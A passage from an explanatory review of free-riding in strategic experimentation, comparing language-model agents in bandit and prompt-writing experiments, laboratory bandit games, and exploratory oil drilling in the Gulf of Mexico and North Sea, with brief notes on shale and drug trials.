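Only the 52% fall was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and each model played in just eight sets of arms. When GPT-OSS agents copied an arm, it was better than the best one they had found themselves in 93% of comparable cases. But they settled on the first good arms and tried far fewer arms in total. Qwen agents sometimes spent so long deciding whom to watch that they reached their text limit before choosing an arm.

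Free-riding would reduce exploration, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because a player who responds optimally to the others should never do worse than she would alone. If GPT-OSS's lower total reward is a real effect, its agents used the information badly. Forcing agents to search independently in 15% of rounds made GPT-OSS agents try more arms, but groups whose members could see one another still didn't do reliably better than groups whose members couldn't.

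Jha and colleagues then let groups of five agents write, revise and copy instructions for a set of language tasks, using two larger models and six groups per condition. GPT-OSS-120B agents that could see others' work spent 36% of rounds looking at it and used a third less text while learning. GLM-5.3-Flash agents looked in 8% of rounds, and their accuracy averaged 1.3 percentage points higher during learning. For the same amount of text, agents that could see others' work were not significantly more accurate than agents working alone with either model.

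Copying also left the groups with fewer independent ideas. By the end, all five sets of instructions in a typical GPT-OSS group descended from one early revision, whereas those of agents working alone descended from nearly five separate ones. Timing mattered too. GLM agents that looked at others' work four times, spread over the whole experiment, finished 2.4 points ahead of those that looked four times near the start, when there was less worth copying.

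## Do people and firms free-ride as the theory predicts?

Free-riding is hard to recognise in people, as it is in language models. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments*, report that people who choose alone between one known and one unknown option tend to give up on the unknown one too soon. (With several unknown options, people tend to explore too much, and nobody has fully explained the contrast.) So a group may explore too little because its members would also do so alone. To detect free-riding, an experiment has to show that people explore less because others may explore for them.

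### A laboratory game with a control group

Hoelzemann and Klein tested the theory with a version of Cripps, Keller and Rady's game. They recruited 100 people through a university in Sydney, and each played six games in a group of two or three. At any moment, a player could use a safe arm that paid 10 points a second or a risky arm that was good with probability 1/2. A good arm paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, or 25 a second on average, and a bad one never paid. Games ended at random after two minutes on average, which has the same effect as discounting.

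A lone player should explore until her belief falls to 0.233. A planner would continue to 0.164 with two players and 0.127 with three. (The paper lists 0.103 and 0.054, which don't fit its own formula, but its predicted payoffs do fit the formula and its tests don't use these two figures.)

In half of the groups, all the members' risky arms had the same quality, so players could learn about their own arms from one another's results. In the control groups, each player's risky arm was good or bad independently of the others. Hoelzemann and Klein let players in both kinds of group see one another's choices and payoffs and used the same random draws for both, so the groups differed only in whether a partner's results were informative.

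Less exploration in the linked groups would not prove free-riding, because beliefs fall faster when several people explore the same arm. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore compared players who held similar beliefs. Between 0.233 and about 0.35, a lone player should explore. But in every Markov perfect equilibrium of the linked game, at least one player uses the safe arm in this range and lets the others explore. (Players could not divide their effort between the arms, which rules out the symmetric equilibrium.)

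| | Pairs (linked / control) | Groups of three (linked / control) |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent exploring, all beliefs | 59% / 82% | 54% / 84% |
| Where free-riding can pay | 51% / 78% | 51% / 78% |
| At higher beliefs, where exploring is always best | 68% / 90% | 63% / 93% |
| Time with exactly one explorer | 63% / 20% | 50% / 8% |
| Players who used a single cut-off | 29% / 83% | 33% / 79% |
| Changes of arm per player per game | 3.1 / 0.8 | 2.3 / 0.8 |

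Where players could gain by free-riding, those in linked groups explored 27 percentage points less than those in control groups. Eye-tracking showed that players in linked pairs directed 39% of their looks at their partner's results, compared with 14% in control pairs. Linked players also earned more than control players, averaging 1,236 points against 1,031 in pairs and 1,420 against 981 in groups of three.

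The third row of the table, however, shows that players in linked groups also explored 22 to 30 points less at high beliefs, where a player should explore regardless of what the others do. If we subtract this general gap, only about 5 points of the difference in pairs are specific to the range where a player can benefit from free-riding, and none of the difference in groups of three is. Hoelzemann and Klein's own test of this extra effect was significant for pairs (p = 0.04) but not for groups of three (p = 0.51).

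They suggest that players meant to free-ride at the right beliefs but misjudged when they had reached them. This is plausible, because the screen did not show the current belief and few people could calculate it in their heads. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that people leave exploration to others than that they do so at the beliefs the theory predicts.

### Lonely pioneers

The last three rows of the table help show which equilibrium the players were closest to. Hoelzemann and Klein expected the best equilibrium with punishments to be an obvious choice, because each player only has to use the lone player's cut-off. If players had chosen it, they would have used a single cut-off as often in linked groups as in control groups, and one player would seldom have explored while the others watched.

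Instead, the linked groups had what Hoelzemann and Klein call "lonely pioneers", players who explored alone, and the pioneers kept changing. Some of this would happen by chance. If two players each explored 59% of the time and chose independently, we calculate that exactly one would be exploring about 48% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, so the pairs seem to have avoided exploring together. This matches the Markov perfect equilibria in which players take turns exploring. Control players mostly used a single cut-off, so confusion about the task does not fully explain the linked players' switching.

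However, the players had little reason to look for the best equilibrium. Each member of a pair could expect 1,699 points in the best equilibrium and between 1,688 and 1,691 in the Markov perfect ones, a difference worth about ten Australian cents. The amount of exploration doesn't distinguish the two kinds of equilibrium. Given the random draws in the experiment, pairs would have explored 61% of the time in the best equilibrium and 60% in the Markov perfect ones, and they actually explored 59% of the time.

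Players also did not reliably stop exploring when their belief fell to 0.233. In the few games where beliefs fell lower, linked players still explored between 33% and 51% of the time, when they should have stopped. Control players explored between 66% and 76% of the time, but only those who had already persisted for a long time could reach such a low belief. Hoelzemann and Klein found no sign of an encouragement effect, which fits the theory for conclusive successes. They suggest testing for it where successes are inconclusive.

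### When it is clear who should go first

Identical players have to work out who will explore. *Be My Guinea Pig* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2009) removed this problem by giving the two members of each pair different safe payoffs. The experiment had 52 players and ran for 20 rounds of two periods each. In each period, a player could take the safe payoff or draw three balls, with replacement, from an urn with an unknown share of red balls. Each red ball drawn paid $5. Partners saw each other's draws, and the urn stayed the same for both periods.

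Three draws are worth $7.50 on average if every share of red balls is equally likely, so a player with a safe payoff of $4 should draw in the first period and one with a safe payoff of $12 should not. A player with a safe payoff of $8 gives up 50 cents on average by drawing in the first period, but we calculate that what she learns is worth $1.25 to her in the second. If her partner is going to draw anyway, the information from her own three balls adds only about 14 cents. She should therefore draw if her partner's safe payoff is $12 and wait if it is $4.

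| Safe payoff | Partner's safe payoff | Should draw first | Drew first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $8 | Always | 95% |
| $8 | $4 | Never | 22% |
| $8 | $12 | Always | 47% |
| $12 | $8 | Never | 2% |

The two middle rows differ only in the partner's reason to draw, so comparing them tests for free-riding. The urn and the player's own safe payoff are the same in both, so a dislike of risk should affect choices about equally. Players responded to the partner's reason to draw, but by 25 percentage points instead of the predicted 100.

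Most of the shortfall came from players who should have drawn and didn't. A myopic player would never draw with a safe payoff of $8, because $7.50 is less. About half of the choices in the third row fit this description, and the most common error rate among individual players there was 100%. But myopia alone would make both middle rows zero. Boyce and colleagues conclude that players undervalued information but still considered who else would provide it.

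Mistakes also cost little in the middle rows. We calculate that a player who should have drawn lost an average of 75 cents by waiting, and one who should have waited lost 36 cents by drawing. In the other two rows, where players made few mistakes, a mistake cost about $4.

Players used the results sensibly in the second period. In each treatment, the share of players who drew rose most at the number of red balls that should have persuaded them to draw. They were also about 20 percentage points more likely to draw if they had drawn before, whatever the result.

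Hoelzemann and Klein object that the players did not know how likely each mix of balls was, so their choices may reflect private guesses or a dislike of unknown odds. Hudja and Woods give the same warning about bandit experiments in general. Not knowing the odds could explain why so few players with a safe payoff of $8 drew, but it explains less convincingly why their partner's payoff mattered. The published version, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016), also reports a bias towards too little exploration and a significant strategic effect.

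When only one member of a pair drew, it was the predicted one at least 96% of the time. People seem to work out easily who should explore when payoffs make the choice obvious, and to take turns when they don't.

### Waiting for the neighbour's oil well

Oil companies face a similar choice with far more money at stake. Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, studied 2,255 tracts in previously undrilled areas of the Gulf of Mexico that the US government leased to companies between 1954 and 1979. A company had five years to start exploring or it lost the lease. Neighbouring tracts often share geological features, so a company can learn something about its own chances from a neighbour's well.

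Take two neighbours whose tracts are both worth drilling on current evidence. Let V be the expected profit from drilling now, and W the expected profit, one quarter later, of an owner who has seen her neighbour's result and can give up if it is bad. As with the two shop owners who took turns, each must be indifferent between drilling and waiting. If q is the probability that the neighbour drills this quarter,

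V = δ[qW + (1 − q)V], so q = (1 − δ)V / [δ(W − V)].

Hendricks and Porter put V at $3.65 million in 1972 dollars. A well cost about $1.5 million and had a one-in-two chance of being dry, so seeing the neighbour's result first saved about $0.75 million on average. With δ = 0.99 per quarter, waiting loses little value and a dry well is expensive, so each owner drills with a probability q of only about 5% per quarter until the last quarter, when there is nothing left to wait for. The probability that neither drills before the last quarter is 15%.

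The model therefore predicts a burst of drilling just before leases expire, which is what happened. The table shows the percentage of undrilled tracts that companies began to drill each year, calculated from the published counts. Hendricks and Porter grouped tracts by area and year of sale.

| Tracts in the group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 34% | 25% | 19% | 14% | 35% |
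| More than 20 | 32% | 23% | 15% | 17% | 30% |

A probability of 5% per quarter is about 18% per year, close to the figures for the third and fourth years. Companies never drilled 24% of the tracts, and the model predicts about 25%. These matches are rough because the model has two identical tracts, whereas the Gulf had groups of up to 40 very different ones.

Differences between tracts can explain why drilling slowed at first, since companies drilled the most promising ones early, but not why it sped up again at the end. Changes in the oil price are also an unlikely cause, because real prices were almost constant for most of the period.

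Hendricks and Porter also considered whether neighbours had agreed on a joint plan. A well takes about three months to drill, so partners drilling one tract after another would have finished drilling small groups of tracts long before the leases expired. Yet the drilling pattern was much the same in small and large groups. In about 65% of the groups with ten or fewer tracts, however, drilling ended before the fifth year, so a few neighbours may have coordinated.

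A shortage of rigs or money is harder to rule out. A company that could drill only a few wells a year would start with its best tracts and leave the others until the deadline, even if it had no neighbours. Hendricks and Porter don't measure these limits. If free-riding caused the delay, companies should have drilled sooner in areas where a few of them held most of the leases. Hendricks and Porter test this, and their estimate has the expected sign in the first year but is not statistically significant.

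Hendricks and Porter's evidence that companies learned from their neighbours' results is also weaker than the theory suggests. Companies were more likely to drill after others had drilled nearby, but the number of successful wells mattered less than one would expect. They suggest that companies could see at once that a neighbour was drilling but learned the results only later.

Companies above the same pool of oil compete to extract it, which may give them a reason to hurry, while information spillovers encourage them to wait (Lin 2019, *Do Firms Interact Strategically?*). This competition could therefore hide some free-riding in the data. US authorities encouraged companies to share the revenue from common pools, which weakens the incentive to hurry, but only 383 of the 2,255 tracts had such agreements.

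### What free-riding cost in the North Sea

*Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) estimates the loss from waiting to drill, using data on every exploration well drilled in the main British oil region from 1964 to 1990. The government divided the sea into blocks about 20 kilometres across and licensed them to companies. About one well in five found oil. Success rates on neighbouring blocks had an estimated correlation of 0.47, but wells three or more blocks away revealed almost nothing about a block's chances.

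To separate learning from other causes, Hodgson compares the same block at different times, which removes the effect of any permanent geological advantage. The comparison also controls for anything that changed a company's drilling everywhere in a given month, such as the oil price or the company's budget. Companies still drilled more after nearby successes and less after nearby failures. They responded to rivals' wells 20% to 50% as strongly as to their own.

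Companies were also more likely to explore a block if they held more of the surrounding blocks, and they explored less after rivals received new licences nearby. Both findings fit free-riding, since a company surrounded by rivals can expect to learn more by waiting. But companies may also have sought clusters of blocks where they expected to find oil. Hodgson controlled for beliefs based on past wells, but had no data on which blocks companies applied for.

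British rules let a company keep its well data confidential for about five years, but Hodgson estimates that companies acted as if they learned 64% of rivals' results before publication, perhaps through shared contractors or data exchanges. The estimate is based on comparing how companies responded to their own wells and to rivals' wells. It assumes that companies treat a rival's result, once they hear of it, the same as their own. A company that heard about every well but trusted rivals' results less would respond in much the same way.

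Hodgson then used the estimated model to simulate the industry under other conditions. Surplus here means company and government revenue minus costs, in billions of 2015 dollars.

| Simulation | Blocks developed | Surplus | Surplus discounted to 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated behaviour | 34 | 42.4 | 5.4 |
| No waiting for rivals | 56 | 64.5 | 9.3 |
| All results shared, drilling decisions unchanged | 39 | 52.3 | 7.0 |
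| All results shared, companies adjust | 37 | 39.8 | 4.7 |
| Companies share results and maximise joint profit | 89 | 81.6 | 13.0 |

Without free-riding, firms would have explored about a year and a half earlier, and surplus would have been 52% higher, or 73% higher after discounting. They would have drilled only 8% more exploration wells. Most of the gain would have come from developing more oil fields and developing them sooner.

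In the second row, companies wrongly believe that their rivals will never drill again and that no more results will come out. No government could make them believe this, so although the simulation shows how much waiting costs, it does not forecast what any policy could achieve.

### How long should well data stay secret?

If drilling results stay confidential for longer, companies gain less by waiting for them, but they also drill more wells in places that a rival already knows to be empty. Hodgson simulated confidentiality periods of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 years. Publishing results immediately gave the highest discounted surplus, 28% above that of the existing five-year rule, and 7.5 years also gave a higher surplus than five.

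In simulations, cutting the confidentiality period from five years to zero reduced the number of exploration wells by about 2.5%, because firms free-rode more, and raised the number of blocks developed per well by 11.6%. Each figure comes from a separate simulation that isolates one of these effects. Free-riding increases only slightly because so many results leak out even while they are confidential.

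The ranking is uncertain, however. Immediate publication should be equivalent to the fourth row of the table, where companies share all results and adjust their behaviour. Discounted surplus in that row is 12% lower than under the existing rule, but in the simulation of immediate publication it is 28% higher, so at least one of the two simulations is an unreliable guide to the policy.

The government could also give each company adjacent blocks, so that the company learns mostly from its own wells. Hodgson estimates that this would raise discounted surplus by 4%. But the paper reports identical figures for a different simulation, in which companies expect oil prices to stay constant, so one set may be a copying error.

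Sharing results is valuable, but one reason companies don't sell them to each other is that they compete for later licences, where private data give them an advantage. Hendricks and Porter add that a company planning wells with a neighbour may have to reveal how it interprets seismic surveys. In theory, bargaining can solve only part of the problem. Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), in *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency*, find that clear rights to the information can correct too little drilling, but not the excessive drilling that occurs when companies expect a large pool, because each company still has a reason to hide what it knows.

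### Shale and drug trials

Shale companies may be unsure how best to fracture the rock as well as where to drill. Hodgson reports that Steck (2018) estimated a similar model, in which companies can learn fracturing techniques from one another, and found a significant free-riding effect. Covert (2015) found that companies did not deliberately experiment with these techniques when they were unsure which was best, whereas Hodgson's companies drilled more where the results were harder to predict. Free-riding could explain Covert's finding, but the companies could also have undervalued information, as many of the laboratory players did.

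In drug development, a competitor's failure leaves a larger market for any company that succeeds, but it also suggests that the approach the competitor was testing is less promising. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, found that the bad news about the approach had the stronger effect on companies' decisions. Companies became more than twice as likely to abandon a project when a rival using the same technology failed in the same market.

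A fall in expected demand for treatments of one disease would not explain why the technology mattered. It is harder to rule out that both companies saw the same discouraging research and one gave up first. The result also shows only that companies use information from rivals, which they may do without having delayed a trial to wait for it.

### How large are the losses compared with the theory?

We can compare these cases by the share of a planner's gain over the safe option that the players obtain. In the shop example with public results and a starting belief of 1/2, two shops in the symmetric equilibrium obtain 77% of this gain and ten shops obtain 43%.

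In the laboratory game, using the safe arm throughout would earn 1,200 points on average, and a planner could obtain 1,715 for each member of a pair. Players who take turns as in a Markov perfect equilibrium obtain about 95% of the possible gain in pairs and about 90% in groups of three. Free-riding loses them few points because a player alone could obtain 82% of what a pair could. The experiment can test whether people free-ride, but it was not designed to make free-riding lose them many points.

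In the North Sea simulations, companies obtained 41% of the discounted surplus they could have had by maximising joint profit. This is close to the figure for ten shops, though partly by coincidence. The industry was also fairly crowded, with 25 companies operating about 90% of the licensed blocks, but companies also wasted wells because they could not see all of their rivals' results, which cannot happen when results are public. Removing the incentive to wait closes about half of the gap to the joint maximum.
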